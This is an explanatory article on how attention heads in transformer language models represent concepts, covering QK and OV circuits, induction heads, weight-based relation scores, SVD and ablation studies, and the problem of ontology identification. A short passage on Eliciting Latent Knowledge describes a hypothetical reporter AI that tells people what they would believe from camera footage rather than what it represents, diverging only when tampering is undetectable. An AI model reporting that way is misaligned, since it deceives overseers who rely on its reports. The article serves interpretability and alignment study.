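# What attention heads reveal about the concepts of language models

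## Attention heads, concepts and the idea of a model's ontology

Attention heads are small components of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A large model has thousands of heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that trained networks carry out, have found heads that repeat a name from earlier in a text, heads that turn a word into its opposite and heads that supply the capital of a country. These findings are evidence about how a language model represents the world, including whether it uses the same concepts as people. A concept here is a way of grouping things that a person or a model applies across many situations and wordings.

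### How a transformer processes text

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads that operate in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward layer. The heads move information between token positions, while the MLP processes each position separately.

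*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a description of this process that much later work relies on. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's vector. Every head and every MLP layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

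### What a head computes

A head does two separable things: it settles which positions to read from, and it settles what to write as a result. One matrix governs each. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i, where the head is writing, and xⱼ for the residual stream at an earlier position j (or at i itself). The first matrix, W_QK, gives a score to each pair of positions:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

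The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

The second matrix, W_OV, transforms whatever the head reads, and the head adds the weighted total to the residual stream at position i:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ

Researchers call the scoring part the QK circuit and the writing part the OV circuit. QK stands for the "queries" and "keys" into which engineers factor W_QK, and OV stands for "output" and "value". Working models also divide the scores by a constant, and many adjust them for the distance between the two positions.

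A toy example shows the two matrices at work. Suppose the residual stream has only four numbers, which stand for "this token is a noun", "this token is plural", "a verb is due next" and "make the verb plural". The text so far is "The dogs there", and the model should continue with "bark" and not "barks". Let W_QK have a single non-zero entry, a 3 that links "a verb is due next" at the writing position to "this token is a noun" at the position the head reads. Let W_OV also have a single non-zero entry, a 2 that turns "this token is plural" into "make the verb plural". At the position of "there", the head computes the following:

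| Position read | Residual stream | Score | Attention weight | Added to "make the verb plural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| dogs | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.909 | 1.82 |
| there | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |

The residual stream at "there" changes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1.82), and a later component can use the last number to favour "bark". If the text had "dog" instead of "dogs", the attention weights would be the same, but the head would add nothing to the residual stream.

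In a real model the residual stream has between a few hundred and tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. A head therefore reads and writes a small part of the stream. The split between W_QK and W_OV also limits what a head can express. Elhage and colleagues found an example in models with one attention layer and no MLP layers. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because W_QK links "keep" to "in" and "at", W_OV links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither matrix takes all three words into account.

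### The induction circuit

Attention heads can do more when one uses another's output. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the obvious next word is "Sally", and the basic circuit predicts it in two steps.

1. At the position of "Sally", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds a record to the residual stream, in effect "the previous token was Aunt".
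2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer scores earlier positions by how well these records match the present token. "Sally" carries the matching record, so the attention goes there, and the OV circuit raises the logit for "Sally".

One layer of attention cannot do this, because the record has to exist before another head can match against it. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a model with two layers of attention and nothing else, then tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though knowing which words usually follow others could not help there. They also used ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what the model loses. Removing the contribution of information that passes through the OV circuits of two heads in a row hardly worsened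 the model's predictions. The important interaction between the heads was the first one's effect on where the second attends.

Larger models do something similar with richer information. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the "Aunt Sally" sentence through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They used sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features, which are directions in a model's activations that each stand for one property of the input. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. An attention score is a product of two residual streams and a matrix, so the researchers could split each score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position the head writes to and one at the position it reads from.

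The first step looked much as expected. A "first name" feature on "Sally" interacted with a "title before a name" feature on "Aunt", and the head wrote that the previous token was "Aunt". In the textbook version, the second step matches identical tokens, but here the matching was partly by category. The heads that sent "Sally" forward responded partly to name tokens in general and partly to a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches ran in parallel, one on the token "Mary" and one on being an aunt or uncle.

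Kamath and colleagues checked this by steering, which means adding or scaling a vector inside the model to change its output. They scaled down the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", but only where it entered the QK circuits of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this effect. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending. If ablating a head leaves the output unchanged, that is therefore only weak evidence that the head has no effect.

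Activation patching is the other common intervention. *Attention heads of large language models*, a review by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes it as replacing activations in chosen layers with alternatives, such as those from a different input. An experimenter could run the model on "Aunt Sally" and on "Aunt Clara", then copy one head's output from the second run into the first. If the prediction changes to "Clara", that output carried the name.

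### Three senses in which a head can "store" a concept

Descriptions such as "the antonym head" or "the head that knows colours" run together three different situations.

In the first, the OV weights encode a relation. Given "The opposite of 'small' is" in French, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand". Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads connected features for "small" to features for "large". The strength of such a connection is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly W_OV maps the first feature to the second, so the step from a meaning to its opposite is in these heads' weights. The attention depended in part on an "opposite" feature at the position the heads write to. When the experimenters suppressed this feature, the model answered with "petit" and its synonyms, such as "faible".

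A head's QK weights can also encode a matching rule. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, that attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group, the discordance heads, that attended when they did not. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Steering the colour from yellow to red on the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Their output is only a general signal, something like "plausible property", so it contains nothing specific to bananas.

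It is less clear that the head contains the fact about bananas. Kamath and colleagues also observed that W_QK in the concordance heads mostly has positive eigenvalues, which is roughly what one would expect of a matrix that gives high scores to pairs of similar vectors. That would fit a head that applies a general rule for checking agreement to a "banana" vector after earlier layers have added information about colour to it.

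*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) offers a notation that covers both matrices. It expresses a head's computation as a weighted sum of rules. Each rule matches a pattern "a … b" in the input, where a and b are features, and makes some output feature more or less likely. Because a rule includes both the match and its effect, it describes behaviour that neither matrix specifies alone.

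The remaining possibility is that the head only moves content from elsewhere. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, heads in Haiku attended to the option that had a "correct answer" feature and moved its letter, B, to the end of the prompt. They would have moved C if option C had had the feature instead. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to another option. These heads store neither the letter nor the date. The "Sally" heads also only move content, so a "Sally" feature in their output is not evidence that they contain a concept of Sally.

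Changing the source text helps distinguish a head that copies information from one that stores a relation. A general copying head's output changes with whatever it reads, while an antonym head applies the same relation to every suitable word. Large weights alone are weak evidence of a stored relation. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that components that never interact on real text can still have large weights between them, because so many connections share one narrow residual stream. A strong link between "France" and "Paris" in a weight matrix is therefore a reason to look for a capital-city relation, but it doesn't show that the model uses one.

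### What MLP layers and the residual stream hold

MLP layers account for about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and appear to hold much of what a model has learned about the world. An MLP layer consists of neurons, units that respond more or less strongly to the residual stream at one position. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the strength of its response. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing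 many neurons, but that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces steps, such as going from a city to its state, to small sets of MLP neurons. A head that appears to supply the name of a state may only be delivering a result that an MLP layer has already computed.

The residual stream has no weights of its own, so it holds the working state for the current text and stores nothing from one text to the next. Information that a component adds stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do little except remove such information.

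The residual stream has limited space. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. This is one reason to expect superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has separate dimensions or units. Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers have tried to separate with sparse autoencoders. A related idea, attention superposition, is that one attention behaviour is spread over several heads, each of which also contributes to other behaviours.

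Researchers dispute how much of the mixing in neurons comes from superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its main examples. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimates that roughly 90 percent of these in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied the technical case that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture them. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if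 each neuron is readable, the whole computation may therefore be too large for anyone to follow. The dispute is also only about neurons, so even if Cammarata is right, single heads may or may not have single jobs.

### Ontology identification and ontology mismatch

A model's ontology is the set of concepts, and relations among them, that it uses to represent the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding out which concepts a model uses and how they correspond to human ones. An ontology mismatch exists when the model's concepts do not correspond to human ones, or correspond only in a complicated way.

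The problem entered AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, through questions about how to specify a goal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how one would specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* explains why this is hard even though diamond has a simple definition, carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and build an agent that can only consider hypotheses about worlds made of indivisible atoms. They define its goal as a count of carbon atoms with the right bonds. The agent then finds evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, plus electrons, and keep the same goal. For this agent, the simplest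 hypothesis still available is that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results, so it tries to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer. Its goal no longer refers to real diamonds, because nothing in its new picture of them matches the old definition.

New physics is an extreme case. According to the article, the same trouble should arise much earlier, as soon as an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The concept of a diamond is also far simpler than "person", "consent" or "harm", which a worthwhile goal would include.

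Later work moved the question from what an agent wants to what it will report. In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI's owners want to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal state and reports whether the diamond is still there. To answer honestly, the reporter has to find whatever in the AI's model of the world corresponds to the diamond.

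An AI's concepts might be lower-level than people's, such as atoms where people think of solid objects, or higher-level, such as principles that predict social trends without mentioning individual people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry most about "messy" mismatches, which can't be described as a higher or lower level of the human picture. Their example is language models. Some of the computation inside them is recognisable but a lot is not, and it becomes hard to tell whether a model uses a word to express its own view or to predict what a person would say. Fluent use of the word "aunt" is therefore poor evidence about the concept behind it, which is a large part of the reason for looking inside the model. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds tend to learn the same concepts because the world favours them. If that is right, mapping a model's concepts to human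 ones may be fairly easy.

Authors use the terms differently. *Eliciting latent knowledge* reserves "ontology identification" for the special case in which the model does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human one. Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses it for the engineering problem of getting an agent to have a particular ontology, and calls the question of which ontology the agent already has "ontology specification".

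### Whether "ontology" is the right frame

All of this assumes that a network has something worth calling an ontology, which is open to doubt. The usual picture divides thinking into two phases. One function, O, translates the input into objects and categories, and a second, R, reasons over them, so the system computes R(O(x)). This picture comes from how human thought seems from the inside, and it may not be accurate even for humans. Nothing in a transformer marks where categorising stops and reasoning starts, since every layer does the same kind of operation on the same residual stream. There may be no such point, or there may be many, each giving a different "ontology" for the same network. The banana example gives this doubt some support. Kamath and colleagues looked for a stage at which the model retrieves the fact that bananas are yellow and then reasons from it, and instead found a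 pair of competing attention scores.

The best reply is to drop the two phases. On this view, an ontology is the way a system divides up its computation: which differences in the input it registers, which it ignores, and which internal variables it reuses for different purposes. This definition doesn't require a boundary between layers. The aunt-or-uncle feature is part of Haiku's ontology in this sense, because the model computes it at one position and several heads use it from another.

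If registering a difference is enough to have an ontology, as the reply implies, then a light switch with a sensor has one too, consisting of "bright" and "dark", and finding one in a language model is no great discovery. The reply also doesn't guarantee that the variables will be few or easy to describe. The informative question is how closely particular concepts in a model resemble particular human ones.

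### Four tests of likeness

A model's concept can resemble a human one in some respects and not in others, and different experiments bear on different respects.

The simplest way to compare a model's concept with a human one is to check whether they cover the same things, for example whether whatever represents "aunt" in the model responds to the same people that English speakers would call aunts. Ordinary examples are easy to check, but borderline ones are more informative. The article *ontology identification* gives two: whether carbon-14, which behaves chemically like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for someone who values diamonds, and whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. People have to decide such cases partly by asking what they care about, so there may be no settled human answer for the model to match.

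Two concepts can also have the same members and still differ. Nearly every animal with a heart has kidneys, but "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" mean different things. A second test is therefore whether the concept has the same relations to other concepts. An aunt, for example, is a relative, the female counterpart of an uncle, and usually the sister of a parent. OV weights are a natural place to look for such relations, as with the heads that map "small" to "large".

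A concept might pass both tests and yet play no part in what the model does. The third test is whether the model draws the same inferences with the concept as people do. Researchers have to change the representation and see what follows, because observation alone is not enough. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature, the model lost track of which aunt the text was about, as it should if it uses the concept as people do. Their banana experiment is harder to interpret. The model gives the same answer as people without first retrieving the colour, but people take shortcuts too. Kamath and colleagues note that anyone can see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without multiplying.

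The last criterion is behaviour in unfamiliar cases. The induction heads in the two-layer model passed a small test of this kind, because they kept matching and copying in strings of random tokens unlike any normal text. *Eliciting latent knowledge* shows why richer concepts are much harder to test. One possible reporter translates what the AI represents about the diamond. Another works out what a human observer would believe from the video and reports that instead. If people can judge every training example correctly, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so they agree on members, relations and inferences as far as anyone has checked. Their answers differ only when a thief fakes what the camera shows in a way that no person could detect.

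## Reading relations from a head's weights

Researchers can begin on the first two tests, which concern a concept's members and its relations, without running the model. Training fixes a head's weights, which determine what the head would write for any token it attended to. In principle, researchers can find out whether a head turns countries into capitals by multiplying some matrices and looking up "France" in the result.

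### A table from every token to every token

The calculation needs two more matrices. The embedding matrix, E, has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and this row is the vector that starts off the residual stream. The unembedding matrix, U, converts a residual-stream vector into logits at the end of the model. Suppose a head gives all its attention to "France", and the residual stream there still contains only the token's own row of E. Call that row e. The head adds e·W_OV to the stream at the position where it is writing. If no later component alters this addition, the model multiplies it by U, so the head's effect on the logits is e·W_OV·U, a list with one number per token. Doing the same for every token at once gives:

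M = E·W_OV·U

The entry of M in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" is how much the head raises the logit of "Paris" when it attends to "France". (The formula treats vectors as rows, so W_OV here is the transpose of the matrix in the previous section.) GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so M has about 2.5 billion entries, but a question about France requires only one row.

Elhage and colleagues proposed the formula in 2021, and others used it mostly to confirm what they already suspected about particular heads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used it to survey every head in a model, a method they call MAPS. The formula assumes that the residual stream still holds the bare token, but several layers have usually changed the vector by the time a head reads it. They partly corrected for this by passing each row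 of E through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying, except in the largest model, where the results were better without this step.

### The relation score

MAPS measures how well a head fits a relation by checking M against a list of known pairs. For each pair of a source and a target, such as France and Paris, it takes the k highest entries in the source's row. The relation score is the share of pairs whose target is among them:

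score = (pairs whose target is in the top k) / (all pairs)

Here is an invented head with five pairs and k = 3:

| Country | Three highest entries in its row | Capital | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris, French, Lyon | Paris | yes |
| Egypt | Cairo, Nile, Egyptian | Cairo | yes |
| Chile | Chilean, Santiago, Andes | Santiago | yes |
| Bulgaria | Sofia, Bulgarian, Balkan | Sofia | yes |
| Canada | Toronto, Canadian, Montreal | Ottawa | no |

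The head scores 4/5, or 0.8. With k = 1, Chile would no longer count and the score would drop to 0.6, so the score depends on the choice of k. Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most relations, and to 25 for the Llama-3.1 models, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more versions of the same word. For copying, they used k = 1 and k = 3. Running the same calculation on −M finds heads that suppress a target instead of promoting it.

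They assembled word pairs for 20 relations in four groups: algorithmic (a word to its first letter), knowledge (a country to its capital), linguistic (a verb to its past tense) and translation (English to French or Spanish). The six models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama-3.1. They kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens, which left 45 country-capital pairs for Llama-3.1 and 32 for Pythia.

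A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15 percent. For capitals in Llama-3.1 that means 7 of the 45 pairs, so a head can pass and still miss most of them. The threshold does rule out chance quite well. Elhelo and Geva checked this by replacing each W_OV with a random matrix whose entries had the same mean and spread. In five of the models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 passed, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

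Because the survey covers every head, it isn't confined to one task. Earlier research on GPT-2 small had identified three heads that copy a name into the answer and two that suppress names. MAPS found all five from their weights, along with 21 other name-copying heads, six of which the earlier research had classed as backups. It also found that scores for a relation usually vary gradually from head to head, so there is seldom a single head for a relation such as country to capital.

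### Do the scores predict what the model does?

Elhelo and Geva compared these scores with how the heads behave when the model runs. They gave each model prompts such as "This is a document about England", took every head's output at the last word, multiplied it by U and checked whether "London" was in the top k. This gave each head a second score, based on its behaviour. In Llama-3.1 8B, with attention restricted to the word itself, the correlation between the two scores was 0.71 to 0.95 for 16 of 19 relations. The lowest correlations were 0.46 for products and their makers and 0.44 for workers and their workplaces. No head in the model had a high weight-based score for either of these relations.

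This mainly tests the assumption about bare tokens, because restricting the attention removes the other main difference between M and the running model. When the heads could attend freely, most of the correlations in Llama-3.1 8B changed little, but the one for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

Ablation is the stronger evidence. For each relation, Elhelo and Geva ranked the heads by score and set the outputs of the top ones to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is". They compared the loss with that from removing randomly chosen heads. Some of the results are as follows:

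| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, object to category | 75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

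Removing the 75 highest-scoring heads left Pythia 12B unable to name any of the capitals, while its accuracy on two control tasks went from 0.89 to 0.90. Scoring heads by their weights therefore found some that are necessary for naming capitals. However, only 31 heads pass the 15 percent threshold for this relation, so the other 44 that were removed score below it.

Elhelo and Geva chose control relations that shared fewer than 15 percent of their heads with the target relation. This is a sensible way to show that the damage isn't general, but it leaves out the relations most likely to be affected, such as a country's language if the same heads supply it. The results for Llama-3.1 are also weaker. Removing 154 heads that score for pronouns did not change the 70B model's accuracy on pronouns. Other components may take over, as they did in the "Aunt Sally" experiments, or the model may not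 depend on these heads for such prompts. In either case, a high relation score, like any large weight, does not show that the model relies on the head.

### Automatic descriptions

Checking heads against a list of 20 relations misses any relation not on the list, so Elhelo and Geva also started from each head and generated a description of it. They found the 30 tokens whose vectors are lengthened most by multiplication by the head's W_OV. They then listed the five highest entries in each of those tokens' rows of M and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to describe any pattern or answer "Unclear".

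GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 percent of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96 percent in the middle and upper layers and 20 to 60 percent in the early and last layers. One head in Pythia maps units of time to longer units, such as week to month, month to year, and year to decade. Another maps medical terms to parts of the body, so that "retinal" leads to "eye" and "echocardiography" to "cardiac". A third connects historical figures with years, giving 1943 for Roosevelt and 1800 for Napoleon. None of these three patterns was among the 20 relations.

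Five graduate students checked the descriptions for a random sample of 272 heads. In 80 percent of cases, they judged that GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87 percent of its mistakes, GPT-4o reported a pattern that the students could not see in the list. If the sample is representative, this happened for roughly 17 heads in every 100, and a little under half of the heads have a visible pattern, not 62 percent. GPT-4o seldom missed a pattern when there was one, and the students rated under 2 percent of its descriptions as poor. However, the students could see each description while they judged, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

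### Splitting a head into directions

M treats a head as one large table. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique of linear algebra, breaks the weight matrix itself into simpler parts. It rewrites any matrix W as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. The singular values σ are positive numbers in decreasing order. For each term of W_OV, the head measures how much of u is in what it reads, multiplies by σ and writes that amount of v. Each term of W_QK adds to the attention score when the writing position contains u and the position it reads contains v. The toy head in the previous section has a single W_QK term, where σ is 3, u is "a verb is due next" and v is "this token is a noun". A real head has at most as many terms as it has dimensions, often 64 or 128.

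Multiplying a v vector from W_OV by U gives a list of the tokens it promotes, which may have an obvious theme. Millidge and Black did this for heads and MLP layers in 2022 and used a language model to interpret the lists. Elhelo and Geva object that such lists do not connect inputs with outputs. A list of capitals would suggest that a head deals with capitals, but not that it produces Paris from France. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) continues this work on MLP layers as an alternative to training an auxiliary network such as a sparse autoencoder.

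A head's singular vectors may not correspond to anything the model uses, because they have to be perpendicular even when the model's features aren't. If two singular values are equal, the individual directions are also arbitrary, since rotating the two vectors within their plane gives an equally valid decomposition. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when the correspondence holds. They trained a toy network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was at the position it wrote to and another was at the position it read from. After training, the head's top singular vectors pointed along these two features, which had also become perpendicular to the other 18. The same happened with 20 pairs among 100 features. They also proved that the match is exact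 if the features spread evenly in all directions and the head has only one pair to detect.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so researchers tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features. If they do, a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's attention to a given token. In Pythia-160M, the researchers looked at heads that help complete sentences like "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a bottle to", where the next word should be "Mary". One to four singular vectors were typically enough. When the researchers rotated the vectors at random and kept the singular values the same, the attention was no longer concentrated in a few vectors. This evidence is indirect, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

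The vectors that mattered often had some of the smallest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) similarly reports that in transformer weights more generally, both the smallest and the largest singular values differ from those of random matrices. Anyone who reads only the few directions with the largest singular values may therefore miss the ones a head uses.

### The signals that make a head attend

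The decomposition of W_QK has become the basis for tracing why a head attends where it does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called ACC++, after "attention-causal communication", which uses one run of the model on one prompt as well as the weights. For a head that attends strongly to some token, ACC++ takes what each earlier component has added to the residual stream and projects it onto each singular vector of the head's W_QK. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals, and ACC++ repeats the process for the components that produced them.

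To find out whether the signals mean anything, Franco and colleagues collected passages in which each signal was strong and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. A second model then had to use the description to tell such passages from random ones. The descriptions worked better than chance for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. This is a weak test, since even a vague description can beat chance.

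In one of their traces, Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An MLP layer adds a signal at "is" that makes a head in the next layer attend to "geographic associations" at "Dallas", and the head writes "Austin" at the end of the prompt. ACC++ does not trace what causes an MLP layer's signal, so the trace omits part of the route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

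A second case shows what W_OV leaves out. GPT-2 Small has a head that copies the recipient's name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and MAPS correctly classes it as a name copier. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head copies "Kelly" because four earlier heads have marked that name with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first in the pair, this signal doesn't help, so the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. The model produces the same name a person would, but it does so partly by using the order of the names rather than who is giving something to whom. Franco and colleagues also found that a multilingual model, mGPT, uses many of the same components for such sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, though some of the signals between them are language-specific.

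### Reading a head without words

Some properties of a head can be read from its weights without any vocabulary. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, studied models with rotary position encoding, a common scheme in which the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. In effect, such a head has a different W_QK for each distance Δ. Bento's quantity ρ (rho) measures how much the matrix changes:

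ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_QK(Δ) − W_QK(0)‖² / ‖W_QK(0)‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the distance Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of the longest text the model handles. If ρ is 0, the head's scores are the same at all these distances.

Induction heads have to find a match wherever it occurs, so they should have a low ρ. In November 2026, Bento reported that they do in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between ρ and a head's measured induction behaviour was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were always among the lowest 7 to 30 percent of heads by ρ. This narrows the search, but in a model with 1,000 heads, the lowest 30 percent is still 300 heads. Bento describes a low ρ as necessary for induction but not sufficient. A low ρ also doesn't show which words or meanings a head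 matches.

A replication study from the same month suggests that this difference between structure and content is general. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level transformers, one trained on Python code, one on romanized Japanese and one on English, with their embedding and unembedding matrices removed. Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run the networks. In all 15 attempts, its list of induction heads included the correct one, which it found by multiplying out the QK and OV matrices and checking how heads in different layers fit together. But when Kundu asked what language the network had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times.

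The content may still have been recoverable. In the study by Takehi and colleagues that Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts on similar networks. Kundu's result does show how much reading meanings depends on E and U. Without them there is no M, and a head that maps one word to another is only a map between unlabelled directions.

### What a match leaves open

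MAPS has some practical limits. M has only single tokens as inputs and outputs, so it cannot represent an idiom or a rule about position. It also covers the early layers poorly. However, scores from single tokens often apply to longer inputs too. Elhelo and Geva tested names and words that take several tokens in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the single-token scores predicted the heads' behaviour about as well as they had for single-token inputs, or better.

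Leaving out context is a more serious problem, because M shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but W_QK determines whether it does. One head in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88, computed from its weights. After "This is a document about", it promoted the name in only 23 percent of cases, but in a prompt of repeated names it did so in 92 percent. MAPS would also miss what the concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do, because they make their comparisons in W_QK. The concept lens, a related technique, recovers some of the context by applying OV weights to a word's representation in a running model instead of its row of E.

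The most serious difficulty is that people choose the relations in advance. A relation score measures how well a human relation fits a head, but other relations might fit it as well or better. The invented head in the table above scores 0.8 for capitals, but "largest city" fits all five rows, because Paris, Cairo, Santiago and Sofia are also the largest cities in their countries and the head gives Toronto for Canada. A looser relation, such as "words that often occur near the name of this country", fits them too and would also explain "French", "Nile" and "Andes". Ablation would not distinguish between these relations, since removing the head would damage the model's answers about capitals whichever one was right. Real heads often score for several relations at once. In GPT-2 medium, for example, many of the name-copying heads also pass the threshold for capitals, for languages and for the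 year after a given year.

Testing countries like Canada, Australia and Turkey, where the capital is not the largest city, would separate two of the hypotheses, and counting the other words in the top k would help test the third. But someone has to think of the hypotheses first, and they will tend to be relations people have words for. Automatic description only reduces this problem, because GPT-4o learned from human writing and was instructed to describe a pattern in a sentence or answer "Unclear". If a head groups words in a consistent way that English has no short description for, GPT-4o would probably answer "Unclear", just as it would for a head with no pattern.

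## Splitting heads into features

Another possible reason GPT-4o answered "Unclear" for so many heads in the MAPS survey is that a single head may be the wrong thing to describe, because it does several jobs at once or only part of one.

### Why a head may be the wrong unit

A head that carries out several unrelated behaviours is polysemantic. Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also copy words and help to form acronyms and compare numbers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites these heads as evidence that several behaviours can share one head. It also cites a survey of GPT-2 that failed to interpret more than 90 percent of its heads. MAPS interpreted a larger share, but it looked for a pattern only among the 30 tokens that a head affects most, and that pattern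 may reflect only one of the head's many behaviours.

Attention superposition makes the problem worse, because no single head contains the whole behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that this is possible with a toy model that fitted five attention behaviours into two heads. Superposition would be one explanation for why MAPS scores vary gradually.

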